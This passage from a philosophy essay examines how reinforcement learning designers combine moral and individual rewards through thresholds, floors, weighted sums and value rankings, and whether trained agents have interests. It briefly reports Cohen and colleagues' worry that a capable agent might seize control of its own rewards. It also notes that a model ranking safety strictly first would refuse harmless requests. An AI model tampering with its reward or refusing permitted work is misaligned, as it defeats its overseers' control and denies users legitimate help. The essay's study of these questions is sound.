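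*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that the few earlier methods for such tasks were heuristics without guarantees, and that some could fail to get the agent to its goal. Skalse and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to a policy that is best under the plain ranking.

Some researchers prefer a gradual trade-off to a cut-off. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert discuss an agent that gives losses on any objective much more weight than gains, and each further gain less weight than the one before. In BreakableBottles, a simple test problem, this agent found a solution faster than one that first had to reach a safety threshold.

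The function 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> has roughly this shape. It turns a gain of 2 into 0.86 and a loss of 2 into −6.39. If we apply it to each value in the delivery robot's table and add the results, stopping only for emergencies comes first with 1.991, and stopping for anyone comes second with 1.982. This rule can therefore select the compromise too, but it brings back the problem of units, because stopping for anyone comes first if we double the individual values.

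### A floor on moral return

A designer can instead tell the agent to do as well as it can for itself while meeting a moral minimum, or floor, of *c*:

$$\text{maximise } V_I(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_M(\pi) \geq c$$

Here $V_I(\pi)$ and $V_M(\pi)$ are the individual and moral values of policy π. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* calls this general form, with one main objective and limits on the others, a constrained Markov decision process. If the robot has to choose one of its four policies, it stops only for emergencies under a floor of 5, as it does under a threshold of 5.

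The two rules differ when no policy is good enough. With a threshold of 12, the robot does the best it can morally and looks for people to help. A floor of 12 leaves the problem without a solution, but the designer at least learns that the standard can't be met.

A common way to train an agent with a floor is to turn the constraint into a price. The Lagrangian, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, is

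$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_I(\pi) + \lambda\,(V_M(\pi) - c)$$

where λ, which can't be negative, is the price of falling short by one unit. Training alternates between two steps. The agent looks for the policy with the highest *L* at the present price, and then the algorithm raises λ if the moral value is below the floor or lowers it if the value is above. The designer sets the floor, and the algorithm finds the price. If someone multiplies all the individual rewards by ten, the price settles ten times higher and the behaviour stays the same.

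At any fixed λ, though, *L* is a weighted sum minus a constant, so maximizing it can't produce the emergencies-only policy either. Suppose the floor is 5 and λ starts at 0. The robot never stops, so its moral value is 0, which is below the floor, and λ rises. Once λ passes 0.6, the robot stops for anyone who asks, its moral value jumps to 10, and λ falls again. λ then hovers around 0.6, and the robot keeps switching between the two policies.

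If it follows each policy on half of its days, its average values are 7 and 5. It meets the floor on average and does better for itself than it would by stopping only for emergencies. But on half of its days, it drives past people who have collapsed in the street.

Deschamps and colleagues describe a similar problem for a delivery company with two large customers. If the company sends its lorry to one customer at random each day, both get the same service on average, but on any given day one gets nothing and may cancel its contract. They add that random policies may be ethically questionable where people need strong guarantees, as in medical treatment. A designer could require the moral return to reach the floor every day, not just on average, but the agent would then need to keep track of what it had already earned.

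Even a daily minimum for the moral reward lets good deeds offset bad ones. If the minimum is 5, a robot that scores 8 by helping people could lose 3 by pushing pedestrians off the pavement to save time and still meet it. Separate limits for different kinds of wrong would prevent this trade, but there would be more constraints to set and satisfy.

### A ranking of several values

Designers who split morality into several rewards have to compare those rewards with one another as well as with the agent's own goal. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extend their earlier method for one moral value and rank the agent's own goal, which they call "achievement", together with the moral rewards in a single order.

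Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, an earlier version of this work, give a small example with three values. The third value comes first in the ranking, then the first value, then the second. An agent chooses between four actions with these rewards:

| Action | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Total with weights 3, 1 and 4 |
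|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | 5 | 4 | −1 | 15 |
| *a*₂ | 1 | −2 | 8 | 33 |
| *a*₃ | 4 | 3 | 8 | 47 |
| *a*₄ | 5 | 3 | 2 | 26 |

Actions *a*₂ and *a*₃ tie on the third value, and *a*₃ wins because it is better on the first. The weighted totals give the same order as the ranking: *a*₃, *a*₂, *a*₄, *a*₁.

The ranking defines which policy is ethical, but the agent still trains on a weighted sum. Suitable weights always exist in a finite environment, as they do with a single moral value. For the delivery robot, any weight above 40 leads to the same choice as putting morality strictly first.

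The method has three steps. It computes the part of the convex hull that positive weights can reach, sorts the policies on it by the ranking, and takes the first as the ethical policy, π\*. It then finds the weights by linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a sum subject to linear inequalities:

$$\text{minimise } w \cdot V(\pi^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot V(\pi^*) \geq w \cdot V(\pi) + \varepsilon$$

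The inequality must hold for every other policy π on that part of the hull. Here *w* is the list of weights, $w \cdot V$ is the weighted sum of a policy's values, and ε is a small positive number that rules out ties. All the weights must be positive, and the weight on achievement is fixed at 1 so that the agent's original reward doesn't change. If the designer later changes the ranking, they only need to repeat the second and third steps.

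### The car, the pedestrians and the bumps

The 2023 version tests the method on a simulated car that crosses a small grid. The car earns 14 in achievement for reaching its destination and loses 1 for every other step. It loses 10 in safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 in comfort for driving over a bumpy area. Two pedestrians move partly at random. The ranking is safety, then comfort, then achievement.

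Fourteen policies are on the relevant part of the hull. The ethical one scores 6 for achievement and loses nothing on safety or comfort. The policy that is best for achievement alone scores 10, but loses 20 and 7.5 on the other two values. The paper is inconsistent about which loss belongs to which value. The 20 is probably comfort, since the bumps don't move and hitting two would lose exactly 20, while the 7.5 looks like an average over chance collisions.

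The linear program returned weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.55. With these weights, the ethical policy totals 6 and the selfish one −9.1, and an agent trained by ordinary Q-learning learned the ethical policy.

These weights would be a poor guide outside this grid. If they follow the order in which the paper lists its rewards, the agent's penalty is 7.5 for driving over a bump and 5.5 for hitting a pedestrian. If those two weights are swapped, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is still smaller than the penalty for driving over two bumps. The weights cause no problem on this grid because the car can avoid both bumps and pedestrians. On a street where it had to choose, it might hit a person to keep its passengers comfortable, even though the designer ranked safety first.

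The minimisation can't correct this because the ethical policy loses nothing on safety or comfort. Its weighted total is 6 whatever the weights on those values, so every set of weights that satisfies the inequalities is equally good.

The 2026 paper reports that the ethical behaviour differs with the order of the values. In the 2023 version's grid, swapping safety and comfort would change nothing, since one policy is perfect on both. If achievement ranked above comfort but below safety, the car would drive over bumps whenever this got it to its destination sooner without putting anyone at greater risk. If achievement came first, the car would follow the selfish policy, but the method doesn't allow that order.

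Computation time grows quickly with the number of values. In the 2023 version, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured it on artificial grids with one dimension for each value. The table shows average times for grids seven cells wide.

| Values | States | Time to compute the convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

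The other two steps took about a hundredth of a second at most. Each added value also multiplied the number of states by seven, so the extra values account for only part of the increase. But the time grew by a factor of about 25 between six values and seven, faster than the number of states. Almost all the grids with more than seven values took over ten hours, so using the ten values of Schwartz's theory is far from practical.

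### Whether achievement is a moral value

Knoks and Slavkovik think this approach fits morality better than the cake-baking agent or the Pac-Man agent does, because a list of rewards allows for different kinds of moral reason. But they object to counting achievement as one of the moral values, because it represents the agent's individual goal and so belongs to self-interest. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues took the name from Schwartz's list of basic values, where achievement means competence and personal success. They always rank some other value above achievement because they insist that the end doesn't justify the means.

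That rule protects only the values above achievement. A taxi that ranks safety first, achievement second and honesty third would lie to passengers about the route whenever lying helped it achieve its goal and endangered nobody. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that the method sometimes trains agents to behave immorally. How often this happens depends on which values rank below achievement, since few people would call it immoral for a car to go over a bump to arrive on time.

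They say that if achievement always came last, we could naturally read the agent as choosing the most self-interested of the moral policies. This keeps the two domains separate, but under such a strict ranking the delivery robot would have to spend its days looking for people to help. Anyone who finds that too demanding needs a threshold on the moral values as well.

### The dinner and the drowning child

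Knoks and Slavkovik also object that a fixed ranking gives the same value priority in every situation. The drowning child's welfare matters more than the promised dinner, but most philosophers think that in other situations a promise can matter more than welfare.

Suppose that the child is safe, but her ball has rolled into the pond. Fetching it would please her and make you miss the dinner. We could give the choices these rewards:

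| Choice | Welfare | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Save the drowning child | 100 | −5 |
| Fetch the ball | 1 | −5 |
| Go to dinner | 0 | 0 |

An agent that ranks welfare first saves the drowning child but also misses the promised dinner to fetch the ball. An agent that ranks promises first keeps both dinner appointments and lets the child drown. Neither ranking gets both cases right, but adding the columns with equal weights does. Saving the child then totals 95, fetching the ball −4 and going to dinner 0.

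In these two cases, the problem is that the ranking ignores amounts, which a weighted sum would fix. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method trains its agent on a weighted sum but still has the problem, because it chooses the weights to match the ranking. If welfare ranks first and the agent may meet both situations, the weight on welfare has to be more than five times the weight on promises, so the agent fetches the ball.

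Other reversals don't depend on amounts. If your friend lied to get the promise from you, the promise may give you no reason to go to dinner. Weights don't help here, but the designer can set the penalty for breaking such a promise to 0, as long as the state records how the friend obtained it.

Designers can also let the ranking change with the situation. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) proposes that designers specify the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself and the priorities it should follow under those conditions. Saving fuel might rank below punctuality on the way to an important meeting and above it on a leisure trip, while safety could always rank above comfort. Similarly, the Pac-Man orchestrator changed policies as soon as a ghost became edible.

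This works well for differences between kinds of journey. It works less well in the pond example, where the ball and the drowning child may both appear in the same park on the same afternoon. The designer would have to define the situations so finely that they would settle most of the moral questions by listing situations rather than by ranking objectives.

### Helpfulness and safety in language models

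The same choice of rules arises when researchers train a language model to be useful without helping people do harm. Suppose a user asks for a message that looks as if it comes from a bank, and the rewards for three possible answers are as follows:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 9 | −10 |
| Explain how to recognise such messages | 4 | −0.1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

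A model that puts safety strictly first refuses to give even the explanation, because there is a slight risk that the user will learn from it how to write a better fake. It would refuse many harmless requests for the same reason. If the model instead had a floor of −1 on safety, it would give the explanation, as would a model trained on a weighted sum with any weight on safety between about 0.51 and 40.

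Most of the methods that Vamplew and colleagues described in 2024 combine objectives using some kind of weights. One group trained models on weighted sums of separate rewards for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness. Another used a system that adjusts the balance among 19 objectives, including honesty and safety, to suit the context, which is one way to address Knoks and Slavkovik's complaint about fixed priorities.

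A third method combines the objectives after training instead of adding rewards during it. Researchers start from one trained model, train a separate copy further on each objective, and then average the copies' parameters in whatever proportions suit the user. Changing the trade-off later takes little computation. But somebody has to decide how far users may reduce the weight on safety, and one option is to set a minimum that users can't change.

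The nonmoral goal in this work is helpfulness rather than the self-interest of the agents in the earlier examples. A helpfulness reward measures how useful an answer is to the person who asked, not whether giving it benefits the model. When the user asks for the fake bank message, what he wants conflicts with the interests of the people who would receive it. Helping someone can also be a moral reason in its own right, so the label "nonmoral" is only loosely accurate. A model that gives up some helpfulness for safety is weighing some people's interests against others', which is as much a conflict within morality as one between morality and something else.

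## Whether anything settles a conflict between the two

The man who worked a well-paid shift instead of driving his sick neighbour to the hospital did what was best for him, but he acted wrongly. Someone can accept both verdicts and still ask what he ought to have done, given both his own interests and his neighbour's claim on him. Philosophers call this the all-things-considered ought, or the ought *simpliciter*. Reisner, in *Two Theses about the Distinctness of Practical and Theoretical Normativity*, describes it as the ought that leaves no further intelligible question about what one ought to do. Once we know what the man ought to do all things considered, it makes no sense to ask whether he ought to do it, though we can sensibly ask that about what he morally ought to do.

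Philosophers disagree about whether any such ought exists. The independence claim is only that moral and prudential verdicts can conflict, so it doesn't settle the question. Reisner suggests that two domains differ in the deepest sense only if nothing ranks their final verdicts, but the independence claim doesn't require a difference that deep.

### The rival answers

Copp (1997), in *The Ring of Gyges*, opens by asking whether morality overrides self-interest or the reverse. Overriding is stronger than outweighing. Portmore, in *Morality and Practical Reasons*, explains the difference with the example of a man who needs a cavity filled but is busy at work. If his health reasons only outweigh his work reasons, a more urgent deadline could change the result, but if they override them, even the weakest health reason beats the strongest work reason.

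Some philosophers hold that morality overrides self-interest. *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False* (Case 2016) names Sarah Stroud as one of them and describes her view as a claim about moral obligations. That claim is more plausible than the claim that every moral reason, however slight, outweighs every reason of self-interest.

Portmore thinks that we weigh moral and prudential reasons together and that either kind can outweigh the other. Suppose you have promised to meet a student on Friday afternoon to help with her term paper, but you are tired and would rather nap. Morally you ought to meet her and prudentially you ought to sleep, and Portmore thinks that, all things considered, you ought to meet her. Now suppose you crack a tooth just before the meeting. The pain is excruciating, going to an emergency clinic later would cost thousands of dollars more, and you can't let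 her know. Portmore thinks that your own interests now outweigh the promise.

Someone who thinks obligations override could agree about the tooth by saying that you are no longer obliged to keep the appointment. Portmore separates what a person ought to do from what they are obliged to do, meaning what they could rightly be blamed for not doing. For example, he ought to send his mother flowers on Mother's Day, but is only obliged to send a card. He also says that we ought to do whatever we are obliged to do, so he and Stroud may disagree less than their labels suggest.

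Dale Dorsey also believes in an overall verdict. According to Brown's *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter* (2023), Dorsey thinks that only the all-things-considered standard has authority of its own, and that morality matters because this standard gives us reason to act morally. On this account, morality isn't guaranteed to override self-interest when the two conflict.

Normative pluralists think that each standard, such as morality or self-interest, gives its own verdict, and that there is no further verdict about what a person ought to do overall. Portmore illustrates their view with a chess player who is in check and losing, and who faces four conflicting verdicts. The rules of chess require him to move his king one square to the left, and etiquette requires him to resign. It is in his interest to offer a draw before his opponent notices how bad his position is. Morally, he ought to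 break the rules and use his phone, because he promised to text his wife during the game.

Pluralists reach this conclusion in different ways. Copp argues that no standard could have the authority to rank all the others. Evan Tiffany thinks that all we can do is commit ourselves to a standard, as a hockey fan supports one team over another without believing that some deep truth makes it the right team. Baker, in *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, argues that nobody has given the idea of an overall ought a clear and acceptable meaning. Mathea Slåttholm Sagdahl thinks the idea makes sense but that no such ought exists. Hambly (2024), in *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason*, explains that for Sagdahl, moral reasons are neither stronger nor weaker than prudential ones, nor equally strong.

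Portmore offers everyday speech as evidence against pluralism. When he searched the *New York Times* website in March 2020, he found 820,437 results for "ought", one for "morally ought" and none for "prudentially ought". This is weak evidence, because people leave out words that are clear from context. A client who asks a solicitor what she ought to do doesn't need to say "legally". Portmore's example of a diabetic at a dinner party is stronger evidence. Etiquette requires her to wait to eat until everyone has their food, but if her blood sugar were dangerously low, nobody would tell her that she ought to wait. People seem to use "ought" for what the person has most reason to do, even when etiquette is the obvious topic.

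### A standard for ranking standards

Copp returns to the shepherd Gyges, who can use his magic ring to kill the king and take the throne. Morally he ought not to, and prudentially he ought to. As Baker and Brown reconstruct it, Copp's argument against a further verdict runs as follows:

1. Suppose a standard S settles the conflict. S must then be more important than morality, self-interest and every other standard.
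2. The claim that S is the most important standard is itself normative, so we have to make it from some standard. Call that standard R.
3. If R is the same as S, then S is most important by its own criteria. But morality is most important by moral criteria, and self-interest by prudential ones, so this gives S no special authority.
4. If R is a different standard, it can settle the rank of S only if it has more authority than S. Then S is not the most important standard after all.
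5. Therefore no standard can be the most important.

Owen McLeod replied that step 4 does not lead to a contradiction. S governs how to act, while R governs which standard to accept, so R can have final authority over its own question without displacing S. Brown points out that we can still ask what gives R its authority, then what gives the next standard its authority, and so on without end. Dorsey regards this regress as a serious problem, but David Killoren has argued that it may be harmless.

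Baker is a pluralist too, but he doesn't think Copp's argument works. S might be the most important standard without anything making it so. Many philosophers already accept that the most basic normative facts have no further explanation, and Baker thinks accepting one more would be only a small further commitment. This reply leaves room for a supreme standard but doesn't help us identify one. People who put morality first and people who put self-interest first could each say that their own ranking is a basic fact.

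### What the overall ought is for

Baker's own argument starts from the observation that Gyges already has too many oughts. If we add that he ought *simpliciter* to kill the king, he still morally ought not to. The new ought helps only if it trumps the others or has more authority than they do. But "trump" is a metaphor from card games and "authority" one from politics, and Baker asks what the metaphors literally mean.

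He considers two kinds of answer. One is that Gyges ought to follow the overall ought when it conflicts with the others. But he also prudentially ought to follow the prudential ought, so we have to add that the first of these oughts is the one with authority, and authority is what we were trying to explain. The other is that the overall ought is whichever one moves Gyges to act. But a strong desire could also move him to act, so nothing normative has settled the conflict.

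Brown answers that people deliberating about what to do need a non-arbitrary way to decide, and that the purpose of a judgement about what one ought to do all things considered is to provide it. Making such a judgement commits a person to acting on it, whereas judging only that he prudentially ought to take the shift doesn't yet commit him to anything. Gyges can therefore accept both the moral and the prudential verdict without contradicting himself or committing himself to incompatible acts.

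On this account, what you morally ought to do is what you ought to do if only moral considerations count. A moral reward function plays a similar role, since its optimal policy is the best one for an agent with no other reward. An agent with both rewards still faces the question of what it ought to do when all considerations count.

Brown concedes that this isn't a complete reply to sceptics. It assumes that judging that you ought to do something commits you to intending to do it, which some philosophers deny. It also depends on a disputed theory of how concepts get their subject matter. And it explains what a verdict between morality and self-interest would be without showing that there always is one. Brown allows that moral and prudential considerations may be impossible to compare in some cases. His argument therefore works better against Copp and Baker than against Sagdahl, who already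 grants that the concept makes sense.

### Which standards count

Pluralists need to say which standards give people reasons. Dorsey imagines the Constitution of the Satanic Grave Robbers Society, a set of rules that few of us see any reason to follow. Tiffany seems willing to accept that any well-defined standard gives reasons, including anarchy and rudeness. Case objects that every standard would then have an opposite that also gives reasons, as rudeness does for etiquette and immorality for morality, so nothing could make one act more reasonable than another.

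Copp thinks fewer standards give us reasons, only those that help people deal with a shared problem, as morality helps them live together peacefully. Tiffany asks why living together peacefully is a problem to solve, when a group of anarchists might see too much security as the problem. Case adds that if "problem" just means something most people worry about, it is unclear why their worries should decide what counts as a reason, and if it means something that morally ought to be solved, Copp is relying on morality to show that morality gives us reasons. Someone who believes in an overall ought can say that we ought, all things considered, to care about only some standards.

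Baker thinks his opponents have a similar difficulty. If etiquette gives us genuine reasons, perhaps the Mafia's code of silence does too. Brown replies that we can accept one social convention without accepting them all, and can deny that the norms of machismo give anyone a reason to act. That seems right, but then we have to argue about each standard on its merits. Training algorithms don't help, because they work with any reward function, including the malicious ones that Tennant and colleagues made by reversing their moral rewards.

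### The two doors

Sagdahl avoids this problem by starting from reasons instead of standards. She holds that some facts are genuine reasons, and that they fall into groups that we can't compare. She supports this with Sidgwick's idea that a person can see himself either as a separate individual or as part of a larger whole, and that each point of view reveals different reasons. Hambly objects that we can also see ourselves as members of a family, a nation or a species, and it isn't clear why those points of view shouldn't produce further groups of reasons. He also largely agrees with Derek Parfit, who argued that we can compare the two kinds of reason from the point of view we actually have, without a neutral third one.

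The best-known argument against pluralism uses choices where a great deal is at stake on one side and very little on the other. Philosophers call it the argument from nominal–notable comparisons. In an example from Roger Crisp, which Hambly slightly modifies, you have to go through one of two doors. If you go through door A, you will feel a minor twinge in your leg. If you go through door B, you will feel nothing, but a stranger out of sight will get an extremely painful electric shock. The argument is as follows:

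1. Prudence favours door B and morality favours door A.
2. You ought, all things considered, to go through door A.
3. This is because the stranger's pain is a stronger reason than your twinge.
4. So we can compare at least some moral reasons with prudential ones, and there is sometimes a fact about which of them wins.

A pluralist might say that step 2 only repeats the moral verdict. But the argument can also be made with a case where self-interest wins. Suppose you have promised to return a borrowed pen today, and you can do so only by losing a leg. Most people would say that you ought to keep the leg and return the pen tomorrow. If breaking the promise is morally worse, even slightly, their judgment can't just be repeating the moral verdict.

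Sagdahl (2014), in *The Argument from Nominal–Notable Comparisons, ‘Ought All Things Considered’, and Normative Pluralism*, tries to keep the intuition without comparing the reasons. She suggests that "you ought all things considered" can mean that every relevant standard agrees. She argues that the standards do agree in the case of the doors, given a more sophisticated theory of what is good for us. People who would shock a stranger to avoid a twinge have vices that are likely to make their own lives worse, so door A is also the prudent choice.

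The reply depends on the theory of well-being. If only pleasure matters to well-being, and nobody will ever find out, the twinge is a reason against door A and it is hard to see any reason against door B. Case adds that agreement becomes less likely as pluralists recognise more standards. He also discusses one of Sagdahl's examples, in which someone must pay $200,000 or let everyone in the Falkland Islands die. Sagdahl replied in part that either choice might be rationally acceptable at that price. Case asks what she would say if the price were $3,000.

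Sagdahl also doubts our intuitions about these cases. For prudence to favour door B, you would need to feel no guilt, have no interest in love, respect or virtue, and run almost no risk of punishment. We find it hard to imagine being such a person, and our outrage at them may distort our judgement. Hambly replies that these distortions would also make us doubt our judgement that this person has sufficient reason to choose door A. Sagdahl needs that judgement to be reliable, because she thinks that people always have sufficient reason to do what morality requires.

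In the pen example, Sagdahl can say that morality lets people give their own well-being some priority, so it doesn't require you to lose a leg. Hambly answers with the case of Tom, whose greatest pleasure and main purpose in life is secretly spying on Grace. Spying on her seems to remain wrong however much Tom would lose by stopping, though Hambly concedes to a reviewer that it might make a difference if he would die without it. The example shows that what morality requires doesn't always depend on how much a person would lose by complying. But spying on someone for years is not a trivial wrong, and few people would say that Tom ought to continue, all things considered. Hambly claims only that we may be able to find a suitable case this way.

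Even where morality permits you to put yourself first, Hambly thinks the pluralist says too little. Suppose morality permits you to choose either a tiny moral gain or an enormous benefit to yourself, and prudence requires the benefit. Sagdahl can say that every standard permits you to take the benefit. Hambly finds it overwhelmingly plausible that you ought to take it and would be making a serious mistake if you didn't.

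### The magic contest

Case has a different argument, which doesn't require comparing a moral reason with a prudential one. He gives Gyges another way to become king. The old king is about to abdicate, and the Lydians will choose his successor in a contest of magic tricks. No rule forbids real magic, so Gyges can win the throne honestly.

| | Stay a shepherd | Seize the throne | Win the contest |
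|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Morality | 1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Gyges obviously ought to enter the contest, but neither morality nor self-interest alone can explain why. The contest is morally no better than remaining a shepherd, and it serves his interests no better than seizing the throne. Case concludes that this "ought" depends on both standards. Sagdahl replies that it may be immoral to neglect your own interests for no reason, and imprudent to do wrong for no reason, in which case the contest is best by both standards. Case answers that this reply relies on controversial theories of both morality and well-being, and that it doesn't explain why we would still choose the contest if the standards were labelled X and Y and we knew only that both were genuine.

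This seems to be the strongest argument against the claim that nobody ever ought *simpliciter* to do anything, but it doesn't show that anything settles a conflict between morality and self-interest. Winning the contest Pareto-dominates both alternatives, so every weighted sum with positive weights selects it, as does giving strict priority to either morality or self-interest. Without the contest, the argument doesn't show whether Gyges should stay a shepherd or kill the king.

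Case accepts that pluralists could retreat to a weaker view, on which there is an overall ought but it permits either choice whenever the standards conflict. Like Dorsey, he finds this hard to believe. Murder is morally much worse than lying, so it would be strange if the moral reasons against each always tied with self-interest. Hambly explores a similar view more sympathetically. If the two kinds of reason can't be compared, then perhaps you ought to do either what morality recommends or what prudence recommends, though there is no particular one you ought to do. Similarly, a donkey midway between two equal bales of hay ought to eat one of them, but there is no particular bale it ought to eat.

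### Choosing a rule for combining rewards

If morality overrides self-interest, a designer would naturally rank the moral reward strictly first. But an agent with this ranking would lose a leg to return a pen on time, because any difference in moral reward, however small, would outweigh its self-interest. A designer who thinks that only obligations override self-interest could set a threshold at the level of duty. Alternatively, the designer could hold that returning the pen late is not wrong when returning it on time would mean losing a leg, and give both acts the same moral reward. The moral reward would then depend on how each act affects the agent's own interests, so the designer could no longer write it without consulting the individual reward.

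If Portmore is right that we should weigh the reasons together, a weighted sum fits better. Suppose the individual losses are 1 for the twinge and 1,000 for the leg, and the moral losses are 100 for the electric shock and 1 for the late pen. With any weight on morality between 0.01 and 1,000, the agent chooses door A and keeps its leg.

A single fixed weight is still unlikely to be right everywhere, because the strength of a reason varies with the circumstances. Portmore imagines finding a man struggling to change a flat tyre on a quiet road. You have more reason to stop if nobody else can help him, and less if he ignored your warning last month that he needed new tyres. Some facts can cancel a reason entirely. If you have promised not to let self-interest influence which job candidate you recommend, one candidate's usefulness to you may no longer count in their favour. The designer would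 have to make the weights or rewards depend on these facts and include the facts in the state.

On this view, a weight can also be wrong even if it produces good behaviour. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose their weight in the Public Civility Game to be just large enough to make the agent take the rubbish to the bin, not to estimate how much civility matters compared with getting to work on time. Someone who believes in weighing thinks that this comparison has an answer, at least in many cases, and that the weight should reflect it once the units are fixed.

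Hambly's either-or view has a stranger result if morality recommends the policy with the highest moral reward. The delivery robot is then allowed to never stop for anyone, or to spend its days looking for people to help, but not to stop only for emergencies, because that policy is best by neither standard. Many people would prefer this compromise to both extremes, so a designer who finds the either-or view attractive needs to explain why compromises are ruled out or find a way to allow them.

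If pluralism is true, the designer can use any of these rules, but no further normative fact makes one of them the correct way to resolve the conflict. Choosing a rule only determines how the agent will behave. A pluralist can still criticise that choice morally, for example by saying that it is wrong to build an agent that shocks strangers to avoid slight pain itself. But the pluralist can't say that this moral criticism outranks a prudential argument for building the agent, such as the money the designer would make by selling it.

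### Why a combined reward doesn't show that an overall ought exists

An agent trained on a combined reward always chooses an action, even when morality and self-interest conflict. If two such agents each find a wallet, both take both rewards into account, but the one with a low weight on morality keeps the wallet and the one with a high weight returns it.

If that were enough to establish what an agent ought to do all things considered, it would follow that the agent ought to keep the wallet and also ought to return it. Baker makes the same point about the phrase "all things considered". Two systems can take in the same considerations, weigh them differently and reach opposite conclusions, so a verdict's authority can't come from considering everything. The weighted sum determines what the agent will do, as a coin toss could, but it doesn't establish that the agent ought to do it.

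The two agents' disagreement doesn't show that no weight is correct either, since two kitchen scales can give different readings for a bag of flour that has a definite weight. Designers who want to defend a weight as correct, not just useful, have to argue for it with cases such as the two doors and the cracked tooth.

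## Whether the trained agent has interests or moral motives

Suppose a designer adds the two rewards in the wallet example, giving the moral reward a weight of 1.5. Returning the wallet then earns −1 + 3 = 2, leaving it earns 0, and keeping it earns 5 − 6 = −1. An agent trained on these totals returns the wallet, which also maximizes the only reward it receives. Morality and self-interest no longer seem to conflict, but whether they actually do depends on whether the agent has interests and, if so, which reward represents them.

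### One reward in place of two

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call this step ethical embedding. It turns an environment with two rewards into one with a single reward, so that an agent can learn in it with ordinary algorithms. The agent receives only the sum of the two rewards, so it can't tell which part is moral. It would learn the same policy if the designer had chosen individual rewards of 2, 0 and −1 without thinking about morality.

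Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that behaving ethically in such an environment is "in the best interest of the agent". If the agent's interest is still its individual reward, this is false in the wallet example, because returning the wallet gives the agent 6 units less than keeping it. Their statement is true only if the agent's interest is now the combined reward.

Even then, the independence claim still holds, because it requires only that the agent's interests conflict with morality in some possible environment. If keeping the wallet were worth 20 to the agent instead of 5, the total for keeping it would be 14, and the total for returning it would still be 2. With a weight of 1.5, the agent keeps any wallet worth more than 8 to it. But for an agent that ranks morality strictly first, whatever is best by its ranking is also best by the moral reward. It seems more natural to say that this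 agent gives up its interests whenever morality requires it than to identify its interests with that ranking. If we did identify them, its interests could never conflict with morality.

A weighted moral reward resembles the sanctions that philosophers hoped would give people a self-interested reason to be virtuous. A fine gives a thief a reason to be honest without changing what he wants, so he may steal again once the police have gone. A trained agent is usually different, because designers often stop training when they deploy it, and the finished policy runs without any rewards. The agent keeps returning wallets even though it is no longer rewarded for it, so its training is more like an upbringing than a police force. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe the agent as free to act unethically, but say it incurs penalties for breaking norms while it learns. They also cite the psychologist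 Gerd Gigerenzer, who thinks that people in real environments behave morally by following simple rules of thumb, without maximising anything.

An upbringing can wear off, though. If the agent kept learning after deployment from its individual reward alone, it would learn to keep wallets.

Training therefore doesn't make the independence claim false. The claim compares the moral and prudential standards, and someone raised to enjoy being honest can still lose money because of her honesty. But the prudential standard applies to a program only if things can go well or badly for it.

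### Whether reward is good for the agent

The psychologist Jonathan Baron doubts that reward or punishment has to matter to a learner. His *Existential risks from AI?* (2024) responds to an article in *Science* by Michael Cohen and colleagues, who worry that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learning agent might seize control of its own rewards. Baron thinks this misdescribes reinforcement learning. As psychologists use the term, a reward only has to make the response that led to it more likely, and a punishment only has to make it less likely. He thinks the words "reward" and "punishment" themselves come from treating machines too much like people.

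For example, an agent might start by returning a third of the wallets it finds, leaving a third and keeping a third. Whenever it returns one, training raises the probability that it will return the next, until it returns 99% of them. None of this requires the agent to want the 2 units, or even to represent them.

Baron's description fits some algorithms better than others. An agent that uses Q-learning stores estimates of future reward, so it represents reward in some sense. An agent that predicts the results of several plans and picks the one with the most predicted reward is closer still to what Cohen and colleagues fear. Baron shows that learning from reward doesn't by itself make reward the agent's goal, but some agents may still have that goal.

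Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has also argued that reward shapes an agent without being its goal. An agent might come to pursue something that merely coincided with reward in training. An experiment in Dargasz's *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) seems to show this. She trained an agent on a weighted sum of rewards for delivering packages and for rescuing people who fell into the water at a dangerous spot on the shore. Over 1,000 test runs, it rescued all 877 people who fell in. When she moved the dangerous spot to a bridge, the agent rescued only 61 of 791. The reward for a rescue had not changed, but the agent had apparently learned a route instead of learning to go wherever people needed rescue. This is weak evidence, since an agent that wanted reward but was wrong about where to find it would fail in the same way.

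Baron allows that engineers could build an agent with a sense of self-interest, which would require it to represent its long-term goals, including the goal of having good experiences, and judge how well each possible outcome fitted them. He expects that such an agent would do its task no better, and perhaps worse, because it might get distracted looking for other sources of reward. If engineers built one anyway, he thinks they should also give it a sense of morality, so that it considered outcomes for others as well as for itself. They could fix the trade-off between the two in advance to avoid psychopathy, which he describes as giving too little weight to effects on others. This is close to the design with two reward functions, except that engineers would have built the agent's individual side to represent its own good.

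Whether reward could be good for an agent also depends on what well-being is. If well-being is pleasure, we need some reason to think the agent feels anything when it receives reward. The sign of the reward doesn't give us one. If positive rewards were pleasures and negative ones pains, a designer could make a miserable agent happy by adding 10 to every reward, even though this wouldn't change which policies are optimal in an endless task.

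If well-being is getting what you want, whether trained agents have well-being depends on whether they want anything. Patrick Butlin has argued that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini go further, arguing that some agents built on language models have desires and so may be capable of being well or badly off. Minimal agency falls far short of welfare, and many philosophers would want evidence of consciousness before accepting Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim.

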